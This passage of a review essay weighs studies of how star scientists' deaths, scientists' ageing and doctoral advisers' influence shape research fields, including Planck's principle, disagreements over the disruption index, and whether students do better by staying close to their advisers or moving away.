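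They divided the pairs into the closest 40%, the most distant 15% and a middle group. The table gives the change after the death relative to the middle group. Asterisks mean the same as in the earlier table.

| Collaborators' output | Close | Distant |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | −11.1%* | −13.5%* |
| Papers in the top half by citations | −13.3%* | −9.8%* |
| Papers in the top 15% by citations | −10.6%* | −3.9% |
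| Papers weighted by journal impact | −18.3%* | −3.5% |

Close collaborators declined on every measure. Distant ones wrote fewer papers, but not clearly fewer highly cited ones. The results are much the same when papers written with the star are excluded, so they don't merely reflect the loss of the star's own contributions.

The loss of quality among close collaborators agrees with *Superstar Extinction*, which measured distance by keywords instead of journals. But the losses mostly disappeared when Si and Wang tried three other measures of distance, based on each pair's own citations and reference lists. They calculate that one would expect this if the other measures put many pairs in the wrong groups. That explanation is plausible, but it assumes that their own index sorts the pairs correctly.

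The evidence for the U-shape is weaker. The fall in the number of papers by distant collaborators appears with all three alternative measures, but a test for a U-shape gives a p-value of 0.16, too high to rule out a steady trend. Si and Wang also chose the group boundaries after plotting the results, although they report that other boundaries give similar answers.

Everyone in the study had lost a star, so the study shows which of them did worse but not how they would have done if the star had lived. The middle group published about 4% more papers after the death, an estimate compatible with no change.

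Competition for resources may have altered the effect of a star's death at the star's own institution, where about a tenth of the collaborators worked. Close collaborators there had no clear loss relative to the middle group, whereas distant ones lost between 28% and 37%, depending on the measure. Si and Wang suggest that the death freed laboratory space, students and money that the star and the close collaborators had competed for. The subgroups are small, but this is the only one of their seven ways of dividing the collaborators that produced differences significant at the 5% level.

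### How both results can be true

The loss among collaborators and the 8.6% increase among non-collaborators are compatible because they concern different people. Collaborators write so few of a subfield's papers that they can suffer badly while the subfield holds steady. *Superstar Extinction* allowed for this possibility, noting that when one circle of scientists shrinks after a star's death, "another might expand to slowly take its place".

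The studies also measure different outcomes. *Superstar Extinction* counts everything a collaborator publishes, whereas the later study by Azoulay and colleagues counts everyone's papers in a subfield. A collaborator who switched subfields after the star's death would count as a loss to the old one but might publish as much as before. Some probably did switch, since collaborators' output fell by a fifth in the star's subfield but by only 8% overall. The studies use different samples and weight papers differently, so we can't simply subtract one figure from the other.

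A study of a star's collaborators leaves out the scientists who stayed away. It covers only those the star accepted as partners, who are the most likely to have benefited. It also counts a favour to a collaborator as a gain even when it leaves someone else worse off. Suppose a star's support wins a collaborator a grant that would otherwise have gone to a stranger. After the star dies, the collaborator's loss appears in the data but the stranger's gain does not. Some of the 8% fall among collaborators may therefore be the end of an unfair advantage rather than a loss to science.

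A study of collaborators, like the study of subfields, leaves out most of what a star contributed over a career. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang write that they cannot think of any experiment, natural or otherwise, that would capture the benefits to a field while its star was alive.

Moser, Voena and Waldinger, in *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention*, studied chemists who fled from Nazi Germany to the United States. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields, compared with the fields of other German chemists. The émigrés achieved this mainly by attracting new researchers rather than by making existing ones more productive. In the life sciences, by contrast, newcomers arrived after leading scientists had died. Leaders may attract people to a young field and deter them once it is established, but neither study followed the same leaders through both stages.

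## The case that attachment to old ideas comes with age

Leaders who deter newcomers from an established field are usually decades older than they were when the field was young, so their age may explain what looks like an effect of their position. On this view, both obscure professors and Nobel laureates find it harder every decade to give up the ideas they built their careers on. A field would then open up as its whole older generation retired, and the loss of one prominent person would matter little.

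If this is right, older scientists of every rank should accept new theories later than younger scientists do, and their own research should move further from the newest work as they age.

### Early tests of Planck's principle

Researchers who tested whether older scientists are slower to accept new theories found little evidence that they are. Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978) found that age was a minor factor in how scientists received the theory of evolution after Darwin published it in 1859. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, reports that age had no influence at all on the written opinions of 78 scientists between 1859 and 1869. Diamond later found that age was also a weak factor in the acceptance of cliometrics, which applies economic theory and statistics to history.

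In geology, however, older scientists accepted plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates, sooner than younger ones did. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, suggest that senior scientists may have broader experience to judge by, or less to lose. James Jeans is a counterexample from Planck's own field, physics. He defended the older theory of radiation before he accepted the quantum theory that began with Planck's law (Gorham, 1991).

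These tests are small, and each concerns an idea that was eventually accepted. If older scientists had ever suppressed a good theory for good, it would not appear in such a sample. The tests also measure only acceptance. A geologist who accepted plate tectonics within a year would count as open-minded, even if they spent the next three decades studying the same rocks with the same methods and contributed nothing to the new theory.

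### How scientists' work changes over a career

*Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation* (Cui, Lin and colleagues, *Science*, May 2026) examines what scientists produce rather than what they accept. It covers 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020. It measures age from a scientist's first publication, so "older" here means further into a career.

Cui and colleagues found that as careers lengthened, scientists' papers more often linked ideas that nobody had connected before, but less often displaced established ideas, as measured by the disruption index. Among 64,385 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the chance of producing a paper in the most disruptive 10% fell sharply with career age in every field examined. Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, calls this a "nostalgia effect". That label is too simple, since older scientists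 evidently keep having new ideas even as they become less likely to displace old ones.

In *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, an earlier version of the research, Cui, Wu and Evans (2022) followed 1.1 million scientists who had published at least ten papers over careers of twenty years or more. The scientists cited older work as their careers went on. Over a forty-year career, the average age of their references rose from eight years to twelve, and the share of references at least ten years old rose from 25% to 40%. The work that a scientist cited most often over a whole career typically dated from just before the scientist's first paper.

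This is a mild form of attachment. If a scientist read nothing new after graduating, the average age of their references would rise by twelve months every year. An increase of about one month a year means that the scientists in this sample kept replacing most of what they cited, though not quite as fast as their fields did. The average age of references also varies more between fields than over a career. It is almost 13 years in mathematics and about 7 years in computer science.

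Scientists may begin to favour older literature only after about 40. Gingras, Larivière and colleagues (2008), in *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns*, analysed 6,388 professors in Quebec who had published between 2000 and 2007. Up to the age of 40, the older the professors were, the more recent the literature they cited. After 40 the pattern reversed. They suggest that researchers first build up a basic set of references and add the latest papers to it, and later follow new papers less closely. The study compared people of different ages rather than following the same people over time, so some of the pattern may reflect differences between generations.

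The average paper by their professors attracted fewer citations as the professors approached their early fifties, but more after that. Among those still publishing, the number of papers in the most cited 10% kept rising until age 70. Less active researchers drop out of this second comparison, which makes the older ones who remain look better. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that scientists need to be young to do their best work.

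### Resistance or reputation

Scientists can cite old work without opposing new work, so Cui and colleagues also looked for criticism. In the 2022 version, they used a language model to classify 236 million citations by their wording. The share of papers with at least one critical citation rose by about 15% over thirty years of a career, and critics tended to be further into their careers than the people they criticized. But the "critical" category included any citation that contrasted or compared two works, and scientists routinely compare their results with other people's.

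For the 2026 article, Cui and colleagues used a stricter definition, counting a citation as critical only if it challenged or questioned the cited work or expressed a different view. Two trained annotators labelled 20,000 passages this way, and senior researchers who checked a sample agreed with 89% of the labels. This measure of criticism is more reliable, but it still doesn't measure prejudice, because experienced scientists may criticize more because they have seen similar ideas fail.

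Several of the findings suggest that age itself is only part of the cause, because the pattern also varied with the course of a scientist's career. The references scientists cited got older faster if their most cited paper came in their first five years than if it came after twenty years. They got older more slowly for scientists who changed institution, took up new topics or worked with younger co-authors.

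In the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, James Evans, one of the researchers, compares famous scholars with ageing musicians whose fans want to hear the old hits. Colleagues invite well-known scientists to speak about the work that made their names. This explanation depends more on reputation than on age, so it would apply most strongly to the leaders of a field.

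The results for whole fields are ambiguous in the same way. Cui and colleagues report that fields with a larger share of scientists at least twenty years into their careers took up new topics more slowly. But slow fields might also fail to attract young people. The researchers therefore tested whether the age of a field's scientists helps to predict its later turnover of topics, or the reverse. Ageing usually came first, which favours their view that it slows the uptake of new topics. But something else, such as a shortage of money, could first halt the hiring of young scientists and then slow the arrival of new topics. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot identify the cause.

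### The end of mandatory retirement

A change in American law allowed a better test of cause and effect. From 1994, American universities could no longer require professors to retire at a set age, and Britain made no similar change at the time. If older scientists keep old literature in use, references in American papers should then have become older relative to those in British papers. Cui and colleagues compared the two countries from 1989 to 1999 and concluded that the end of mandatory retirement had caused a sustained shift towards older literature.

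Larrègue and Gingras dispute this in their reply of June 2026. The difference between the countries is statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it is about 0.3 years. When they extended the comparison using the same data, they found that the two countries began to diverge around 1989, five years before the change. They found almost no difference in a second database, where references between 1995 and 2024 were on average 10 years old in American papers and 9.9 years old in British ones. They add that France, Germany and Switzerland still have mandatory retirement for professors, yet none scores higher than the United States for disruption.

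The early divergence is the most damaging of these objections, since a law cannot affect references five years before it takes effect. The four-year delay is not suspicious, because the law let professors stay on one year at a time, so its effect would have built up gradually. A thirty-year average could also hide a small difference that appeared and later disappeared.

The estimate also looks too large for the proposed cause. If references age by about one month per career year, the average career age of American authors would have had to rise by three to four years relative to British authors by 1999 to make references 0.3 years older. Professors near retirement are a small minority of all authors, so keeping them on could hardly have raised the average that much in five years. Cui and colleagues find that working among older colleagues makes a scientist's references older still, which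 might explain some of the discrepancy. Even so, the comparison adds little to the evidence from individual careers.

### What the disruption index records

Larrègue and Gingras also make a more basic objection. They argue that the index records citation habits, and that nobody has shown these habits to reflect the overturning of ideas. Their main example comes from the data behind the 2026 article, which reports that countries with younger scientists, such as China and India, tend to produce more disruptive work. The article's chart does not label the countries with the highest scores. When Larrègue and Gingras added the labels, Iraq and Nigeria ranked highest, with positive scores for 57.5% and 56% of their papers. India ranked 26th, with 34.3%, and China 66th, with 26.9%.

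Age does not explain these gaps. Authors in Iraq were on average 5.2 years into their careers, compared with 5.5 in Nigeria and 5.4 in China, yet Iraq's share of disruptive papers was more than twice China's. High scores were most common in countries with small research systems. The ten highest-scoring countries averaged about 2,600 authors each, and the ten lowest-scoring about 40,000. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that scientists in small systems may cite local work instead of the references used internationally. A paper can then score well, whatever its content, because few people elsewhere cite its sources.

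This shows that the index is a poor guide to differences between countries. It may not invalidate the decline within careers, since most of a scientist's papers come from the same country and field. But citation habits change over a career. Suppose two papers are equally original, but the newcomer's cites little-known recent papers and the senior scientist's cites the field's standard works. Later authors will probably keep citing the standard works, which lowers the senior scientist's score. The ageing of references and the fall in disruption may therefore be partly the same finding.

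Evans himself has helped to show that the index mixes different kinds of contribution. Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, sort each citation of a paper by what else the citing authors cite:

- The citation is foundational if they cite more of the work that builds on the paper than of the work it drew on.
- It is extensional if they cite more of the work the paper drew on.
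- It is generalizing if they cite neither.

They illustrate this with the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. The paper cites an older type of neural network along with many papers that extend it, so that citation is foundational. Its citation of layer normalization, a technique it uses as a component, is generalizing because the paper doesn't mention the research around that technique.

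A paper's disruption index is higher when later authors cite it without citing its sources. About 74% of such citations are generalizing, so a high score often means that people elsewhere found the paper useful, as they might a piece of software or a review, and had no reason to discuss its background. The share of foundational citations is a better sign that a paper changed its field. It identifies Nobel-winning papers more reliably than the disruption index does, and an increase of one standard deviation is associated with 58% to 104% higher odds of a Nobel Prize, depending on the field.

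Fang and Evans report that as scientists get older, foundational citations become slightly more common and generalizing citations become much less common. This suggests that older scientists are at least as likely as younger ones to lay the groundwork for others in their field, but less likely to produce work that people in other fields can use. This change over a career is different from the stubbornness that Planck described.

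The new measures also help explain the ranking of countries. The United States and Britain lead in foundational work, while China and India lead in generalizing work, the kind the disruption index would tend to reward. Larrègue and Gingras would still object, because they reject inferring innovation from any pattern of citations and ask researchers to define innovation before measuring it. The new measures' agreement with Nobel Prizes partly answers that objection, because prize committees read the papers, but it is little evidence about the millions of papers that no committee considers.

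### Scientists who keep changing fields

If attachment to old ideas came simply from years in science, it should affect everyone at about the same rate. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, found that it depends on how a scientist has spent those years. They counted how many fields each scientist had entered and fitted the formula

F = c × N^β

where N is the number of papers published so far, F is the number of fields they cover and c is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly someone moves into new fields. Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics and computer science, has a β of 0.72. Giovanni Abbiendi, a specialist physicist, has a β of 0.23. As the number of papers grows from 10 to 100, the number of fields grows about fivefold at Simon's rate (10^0.72 ≈ 5.2) but only 1.7-fold at Abbiendi's.

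Lin and colleagues then examined 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years. The chance of publishing a paper in the most disruptive 5% fell with career age for everyone, but the quarter with the highest β had a higher chance throughout. Late in their careers, these generalists were about as likely to publish such a paper as specialists were at the start of theirs. The generalists relied less on literature from their early years and published fewer papers.

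Moving between fields therefore seems to slow the decline without preventing it. But this result depends on the disputed index, which may favour generalists because their work probably attracts more readers from other fields, who have little reason to cite a paper's sources. The generalists' advantage may reflect usefulness to outsiders more than the displacement of old ideas. The comparison also does not show that changing fields keeps people inventive, because curious people may both move more and write more original papers.

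### Age or position in the deep learning revolution

A sudden change in machine learning allows a more direct comparison of age with position. In December 2012, a program called AlexNet recognized objects in photographs far more accurately than its rivals. It used deep learning, which relies on neural networks with many layers. Most researchers in the field had considered this approach impractical, but within a few years it had displaced much of the statistical work on which they had built their careers.

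Bao and colleagues followed 5,359 scientists who had published at one of the field's two leading conferences in the ten years before 2013. For each year up to 2022, they compared the text of each scientist's new conference papers with that of their earlier ones. They call this similarity "persistence" and score it from 0 to 100; the average was about 41. After 2012, in years when scientists' persistence was 10 points higher, their papers ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower by citations, but they published about 0.28 more papers.

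The citation penalty was close to zero until 2015 and then grew. The popularity of deep learning accounts for only about a fifth of it, since persistent scientists were also cited less than others working on the same topic in the same year. But when Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of scientists with similar records before 2013, the more persistent member of each pair ranked only about one percentile point lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

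Scientists who had been productive were slower to move away from their earlier work, as were those in long-standing teams. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with about 3 more points of persistence. Fame seems to have mattered much less, since the difference between the bottom and the top of the previous year's citation ranking corresponds to only 1.5 points. Persisting may have been sensible, because a scientist with a steady output has the most to lose from a year spent learning new methods, whatever their reputation.

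These estimates can't show whether age also mattered, because they compare each scientist with the same scientist in other years, which removes fixed differences between older and younger people. The data that Bao and colleagues assembled for the matching are more informative. They divided the scientists who were still publishing after 2013 into a more persistent half, who stayed closer to their old work, and a less persistent half, who moved further from it. Before 2013, the more persistent half had been more productive (by 0.45 standard deviations) and had worked in longer-standing teams (by 0.31). But the two halves barely differed in career age, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

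Persistence is an imperfect measure of resistance, though, because scientists who were already working on neural networks before 2013 had no need to move. Geoffrey Hinton was in his mid-sixties when he co-authored AlexNet, and he had worked on neural networks for decades. Established researchers also helped to build the new field's institutions. Of the 5,359 scientists, 65 submitted papers to the first conference devoted to deep learning, in 2013, and they accounted for 77% of the papers accepted.

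Bao and colleagues compare their results with findings from the life sciences, where outsiders entered a subfield after its star had died. In machine learning, less established researchers may have gained a similar opening while the established ones were still working, because new methods had made the older expertise less valuable. Bao and colleagues warn that this change was unusually fast, was driven partly by industry, and happened in a field that publishes through annual conferences. In fields where it takes longer to show that new methods work, established scientists may keep their advantage for much longer.

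## The case that advisers pass their topics and habits to students

A field's leaders train many of the people who will replace them. A student who spends five years in a leader's laboratory learns which questions are worth asking and which methods to trust, and may still work that way long after the leader dies. A field could therefore retain the same questions and methods even if nobody excluded newcomers or grew stubborn with age.

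At least in economics, a few advisers train enough students for their influence to matter. In *Dissertation Paths*, Angrist and Diederichs (2024) studied doctoral graduates of eight elite American universities between 1989 and 2023. The busiest 10% of the 2,499 advisers accounted for about half of all advising relationships, and the least busy half accounted for about a tenth.

Researchers can fairly easily show that students resemble their advisers, but it is much harder to show that the students would have worked differently under someone else.

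### How closely students resemble their advisers

In *Reproduction of Scientists*, Woo and Shibayama compared the dissertations of American doctoral students with their advisers' papers. Their main sample has 17,011 advisers, each with at least three students, and 78,102 students in total. A language model converted each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, the same measure that Si and Wang applied to journals. A student's distance from the adviser is the median distance between the dissertation and the papers the adviser published in the eleven years up to the dissertation, excluding papers the two wrote together.

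Suppose an adviser has five such papers, at distances of 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 from a student's dissertation. The student's score is 0.7, even though the dissertation is very close to one of the papers. The measure can therefore make students of an adviser with several projects look more independent than they are.

The average distance is 0.71, which Woo and Shibayama describe as reasonable similarity. But they do not report the average distance between students and other professors in the same field, so we can't tell whether students follow their own adviser or just work in the same field.

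Their results on students' later careers are more informative. Students whose dissertations were further from their adviser's work went on to publish on a wider range of subjects, even after adjusting for how many papers they wrote. Some of this may be automatic, since a student who writes a distant dissertation but also publishes with the adviser starts out with papers in two areas.

Students may take on working habits as well as topics. Lin and colleagues compared 87,840 scientists with their main advisers on the exponent β, which measures how quickly someone enters new fields as their papers accumulate. Generalists, who stay inventive longer than specialists, tended to have trained under generalists, and specialists under specialists. The correlation between adviser and student fell by about 0.006 with each later student, so it would be about 0.05 lower for an adviser's tenth student than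 for the first. It also fell by about 0.001 for each additional year between the adviser's career age and the student's.

Lin and colleagues infer that advisers pass on their research style and that their influence fades as they become more senior. That is plausible, since a senior adviser may leave daily supervision to others. But an adviser and student far apart in age also trained at different times, and generalists became rarer during the twentieth century in all ten disciplines the researchers examined. Advisers and students also usually share a discipline, so a student may have picked up its habits rather than the adviser's.

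### Students with two advisers

Many scientists train under more than one person and so can combine what they learn. In the life sciences, a doctoral graduate usually spends several more years as a postdoc in someone else's laboratory. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 scientists who had both a graduate and a postdoctoral adviser, most of them in neuroscience. They compared the wording of abstracts published before the end of the postdoc, again leaving out joint papers. They counted the roughly 40% who later trained at least one student or postdoc as having stayed in academic research.

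Those who stayed had done work closer in content to that of both advisers than those who left, and their two advisers had been less similar to each other. Liénard and colleagues call this combining of different advisers' work intellectual synthesis. For example, a student might learn to record from neurons in one laboratory and to build statistical models in another, then use the models to analyse the recordings. If such synthesis is common, students can inherit a great deal from their advisers and still do work that neither adviser would have done.

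The evidence that the graduate adviser's ideas matter is weaker than this comparison suggests. When Liénard and colleagues combined all the factors in one model, similarity to the graduate adviser did not improve its predictions, and they dropped that factor. Similarity to the postdoctoral adviser still predicted staying in research, as did the difference between the two advisers. The advisers' training records improved the predictions more than any measure of content. The odds of staying in research were 8.9% higher for each additional person the postdoctoral adviser trained per decade.

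Advisers who train many people thus tend to train others who do the same. Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) had looked for this habit among mathematicians in *The role of mentorship in protégé performance*. According to Liénard and colleagues, mathematicians in that data who had older advisers went on to train fewer students. In the life sciences, by contrast, an older postdoctoral adviser slightly improved a scientist's chances of staying in research, and the graduate adviser's age made no clear difference.

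Training under people with different expertise also carries a risk. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) examined the careers of more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Scientists whose doctoral supervisors differed in expertise were more likely to train many students later, but also more likely to train none. These supervisors oversaw the same doctorate, whereas the life scientists learned from one adviser after the other. Learning from advisers in sequence may make it easier to combine their expertise.

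### What the adviser gains and what the student gains

Advisers have a reason to keep students' research close to their own. Woo and Shibayama found that advisers whose students wrote dissertations further from the adviser's work published noticeably fewer papers, probably because they had fewer chances to coauthor with those students. But these advisers and their students together usually covered a slightly wider range of subjects. The number of students who became advisers themselves was about the same either way.

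For the students, the effect of distance depended on how many others the adviser had trained. Woo and Shibayama borrow an idea from ecology, where offspring that settle far from their parents avoid competing with their siblings. Students of the same adviser likewise compete for the same jobs, so those with many academic siblings may benefit from spreading out. The researchers estimated how the risk of ceasing to publish changes when an adviser's students work one standard deviation further from the adviser. For an adviser with n students, their model multiplies the risk by

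exp(0.101 − 0.046 × ln n)

With three students, distance was associated with a 5% higher risk. With nine there was no difference in risk, and with twenty the risk was 4% lower. Distance also seemed safer in fields where topics changed quickly. It was associated with a 3% lower risk in very fast-changing fields (two standard deviations above the average) and a 5% higher risk in very slow-changing ones.

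These effects are small. Woo and Shibayama write that distance is associated with earlier exit on average, but the estimated increase is 0.8%, which is compatible with no effect. They also report that in fast-changing fields, advisers who let students range widely produced more future advisers, but the evidence for this is weak (p between 0.05 and 0.1).

Even so, the results suggest a conflict of interest in large research groups, the kind that leading scientists tend to run. The adviser gains papers when students stay close, but the students may do slightly better by spreading out.

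### Early rewards for staying close

Biomedical scientists who stay close to their adviser's research do better in their first years of independence. Ding, Liu and colleagues, in *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists’ Early-Career Performance*, followed 11,289 new faculty members who had trained in 5,632 American laboratories between 1985 and 2009. They used publication records to measure how much each person's research overlapped with the adviser's, then examined each person's first ten years running a laboratory.

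Scientists with more overlap were more likely to win an R01, the NIH's main grant for independent researchers. They also won more and larger R01s, published more papers and received more citations.

According to Ding and colleagues, a student whose work overlaps with the adviser's may gain tacit knowledge (skills that are hard to learn from written instructions) and benefit from the adviser's reputation, but may also seem to lack independence or end up competing with the adviser. Overlap was associated with better results, so the benefits seem to outweigh the drawbacks. Comparisons between newer and more mature fields, and between advisers of different status, suggested that tacit knowledge mattered more than reputation.

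The evidence for an advantage in grants and papers is stronger than the evidence for an advantage in influence. In an earlier version of the study, which covered 15,271 scientists trained since 1972, Ding and colleagues called the evidence on scientific impact weak. In both versions, scientists who stayed close to their advisers did not publish less disruptive work, though the disruption index measures originality poorly.

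In the earlier version, Ding and colleagues also found that the advantage of overlap shrank as the adviser's status rose. This held when they compared students of the same adviser, and again when they used the dates on which advisers won major awards, which suddenly raised their status. If the benefit came from the adviser's reputation, overlap should have helped more under a famous adviser. Students of famous advisers therefore seem to have less to gain from staying close than students of ordinary professors. If they stay close anyway, they must have some other reason, such as interest in the subject.

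### Later rewards for moving away

Studies of whole careers support nearly the opposite advice. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) followed 37,157 advisers and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics from 1960 to 2017. To compare students of equal talent who had learned from advisers of different ability, the study matched advisers who would later win a major prize with others who never did. The matched advisers were alike on eleven characteristics up to the year of the prize, including citations, number of students and the rank of their university. Students who chose between them could not have known which adviser would win.

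The two groups of students started out much alike. About 5% of each group got their first job at a university in the top rank, and about 65% at one in the second. In the raw data, students of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize as the other students. Adjusting for other differences, Ma and colleagues found that they were 2.1 times as likely.

Students were also more successful if they worked on different topics from their advisers and wrote a smaller share of their papers with them. In the model, the log odds of winning a prize fall by 1.5 as the share of joint papers rises from 0 to 100%. A rise from 10% to 40%, which is more typical of real choices, would lower the log odds by 0.45 and the odds by 36% (exp(−0.45) ≈ 0.64).

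The researchers conclude that the best students learn how their advisers think and apply that thinking elsewhere. Brian Uzzi told Kellogg Insight, a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, that students should "take their mentor's tacit knowledge, and do something that breaks new ground." He shares Ding and colleagues' view of what advisers pass on, but not of where students should use it.

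The matching is careful, but it uses only what is in publication and employment records. The most able students may have been best at recognizing exceptional scientists before the prize committees did. Prizewinners can also nominate their former students for prizes. Ma and colleagues found much the same results for students who had graduated at least ten years before their adviser's prize, so those students probably did not choose their adviser because they expected the prize. But a prizewinner can still help someone who graduated long ago.

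*The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) suggests that students seem to do best when they take a middle course between following their advisers and breaking away. It covers more than 500,000 pairs of advisers and students in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. For each pair, the researchers drew a network of all the papers either person had written, linked two papers if another paper cited both, and counted clusters of at least ten papers as topics. They called a topic primary if the adviser had published more papers in it than in his or her median topic, and secondary otherwise. For example, an adviser with 40, 20, 10 and 5 papers in four topics has a median of 15, so the first two topics are primary and the last two secondary. Any topic in which only the student had published counted as new.

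In all three fields, students' career citations rose with the distance between their work and their adviser's up to a point, then fell. Xing and colleagues found this pattern whether they measured distance by citations or by the wording of papers. The most successful students, who reached the top 20% by citations and eventually surpassed their advisers, typically began in the adviser's secondary topics and later added new ones.

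Few students surpassed their advisers in their advisers' primary topics. In chemistry, about 2% did so in both primary and secondary topics and 1% in primary topics alone, compared with 37% in secondary topics alone. But an adviser's primary topics are by definition those in which the adviser has published most, so it would be surprising if students often overtook them there, even if moving to other topics had no advantage.

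Xing and colleagues also distinguish working with the adviser from working with the adviser's collaborators. Students who shared more collaborators with their adviser had more career citations in all three fields. In chemistry and neuroscience, students who kept publishing with the adviser after the first five years had fewer career citations. In physics, students who published with the adviser during the first five years had fewer.

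Computer scientists who stop publishing with their advisers are also cited more on average. Rosenfeld and Maksimov (2022), in *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?*, sorted 3,401 graduates by the share of papers they wrote with their adviser in each of the first five years after the doctorate. About 57% stopped almost at once, 34% stopped gradually and 9% continued. At five years, those who stopped almost at once averaged 2,311 citations, those who stopped gradually 1,924 and those who continued 1,622. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance.

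Rosenfeld and Maksimov advise young computer scientists to stop collaborating with their doctoral advisers, "the sooner, the better," but their data do not show that stopping helps. The graduates who stopped at once were already more independent as students, having written 49% of their papers with their advisers, compared with 69% for those who continued. They may have stopped because they were strong students who needed their advisers less.

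Two students of the same adviser differed in how much they kept publishing with the adviser after graduating. In the year after his doctorate, Wade Trappe, who works on cybersecurity, wrote seven of his eight papers with the adviser. That fell to four of eight the next year, two of nine the year after, and then none. Zhu Han wrote almost 50 papers with the adviser after graduating, and has been among the most cited 1% of researchers in the world since 2017.

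### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree less once topics are separated from co-authorship. A scientist can stay on the adviser's topic without publishing with the adviser, or keep publishing with the adviser on something new. Rosenfeld and Maksimov measured only co-authorship, so their result does not contradict the finding that topic overlap helps people win grants. The table compares the studies that measured topics or content.

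| Study | Outcome | Scientists covered | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liénard and colleagues | Staying in research | Life scientists who did a postdoc | Close to the postdoctoral adviser |
| Ding and colleagues | Grants and papers in the first ten years | Biomedical scientists with their own laboratory | Close |
| Ma and colleagues | Prizes and academy membership | Four broad fields | Distant |
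| Xing and colleagues | Citations over a whole career | Three fields, careers of at least 30 years | In between |

Staying close to an adviser's topics tends to accompany early success, but students who move some distance away tend to do better over a lifetime. This makes sense because reviewers of a first grant need to believe that the applicant can do the work, which is easiest to show on a familiar subject. A prize usually requires an achievement that people do not attribute to someone else. The careers that Xing and colleagues traced fit this account. In the first ten years, students earned about as much credit from their adviser's primary topics as from the secondary ones. The secondary topics earned more than the primary ones in the second decade, and new topics did so in the third.

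Early results can also be a poor guide to later ones. In the study by Ma and colleagues, students of future prizewinners received fewer citations than other students for about ten years after graduating, averaging 28 a year against 37, and then overtook them. A study that stopped after ten years would therefore have ranked the two groups in the wrong order. This comparison is about the adviser's quality, so it does not show that the benefits of distance come late.

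The inverted U offers another explanation. If a middle distance is best, whether people benefit from moving closer or further away depends on where they start. Ding and colleagues may have studied mostly people who started too far away, and Ma and colleagues mostly people who started too close. Nobody can check this from the published results, because each study measures distance on its own scale.

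Part of the lifetime advantage may also be an illusion caused by who remains in the data. Suppose 100 students stay close to their advisers and 100 move away, and six in each group win a major prize. If 60 of the first group and 30 of the second have long careers, including all the prizewinners, a study of long careers would find that 10% of those who stayed close won prizes, compared with 20% of those who moved away. Moving away would seem to double the chance of a prize, although it made no difference.

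Xing and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their main results required careers of at least 30 years, so they could not count students who tried to become independent early and left. But the real gap in survival is probably much smaller than in the example. Woo and Shibayama found differences of only about 5% in the risk of leaving, and in large groups the students who moved away were less likely to leave. Differences in survival may therefore exaggerate the rewards of distance, but they seem too small to account for all of them.

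If the difference in timing is real, advisers can influence what their students study without intending to. Young scientists must win jobs and grants in their first decade, when staying close to their adviser's work helps most. Many could spend those years on their adviser's topics even if they would do better in the end by leaving.

### Influence or choice

Students choose their advisers, which is the main difficulty for the argument. A student who arrives at university fascinated by sleep will look for a sleep laboratory and write a dissertation about sleep. The dissertation would resemble the adviser's papers even if the adviser had taught the student nothing.

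Advisers also choose their students. Ma and colleagues cite a survey of 62 highly productive advisers, who overwhelmingly named students with careers essentially identical to the adviser's own as their most successful. Advisers who think this way may accept applicants who share their interests and give them the most help.

Angrist and Diederichs tried to separate influence from choice. They first compared 5,682 individuals who completed economics doctorates between 1994 and 2017. These graduates published an average of 1.5 articles in influential journals within six years. Students who cited one of their advisers in their thesis, which the researchers took as a sign of shared interests, published 0.25 more articles than those who did not. Students also published more if their advisers published more or had earlier students who did well.

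Students' choice of adviser could explain all of these comparisons. Suppose a department has five strong students, who will each publish three articles whoever advises them, and five weaker ones, who will each publish one. If the strong students all choose the same famous professor, that professor's students will average three articles and everyone else's will average one. The professor will seem to add two articles per student, but the department's average would be two with or without the professor.

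Angrist and Diederichs therefore compared averages for whole universities over time. If a certain kind of adviser helps students, a university's graduates should do better on average in years when it has more advisers of that kind. This comparison doesn't depend on which student chose which adviser within the university. The table compares the two methods, with standard errors in brackets.

| Change in a student's articles | Comparing individuals | Comparing universities over time |
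|---|---|---|
| Per additional article by the student's advisers | +0.09 (0.01) | +0.17 (0.05) |
| Per additional article by the advisers' earlier students | +0.29 (0.04) | +0.16 (0.20) |
| If the thesis cites an adviser | +0.25 (0.07) | +0.64 (0.66) |

Only the advisers' own publishing has a clear effect by both methods. Angrist and Diederichs conclude that successful advisers attract promising students without necessarily improving them. That may be right, but most of the university-level estimates are too imprecise to support it. For theses that cite an adviser, the estimate ranges from a loss of about 0.7 articles to a gain of about 2, and Angrist and Diederichs themselves call it uninformative. This is the only measure of intellectual closeness, so it remains unclear whether advisers help students with similar interests.

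The method also does not control for students choosing a university because of who teaches there. If strong applicants follow a famous economist to a new university, that university's average will rise even if the economist teaches them nothing.

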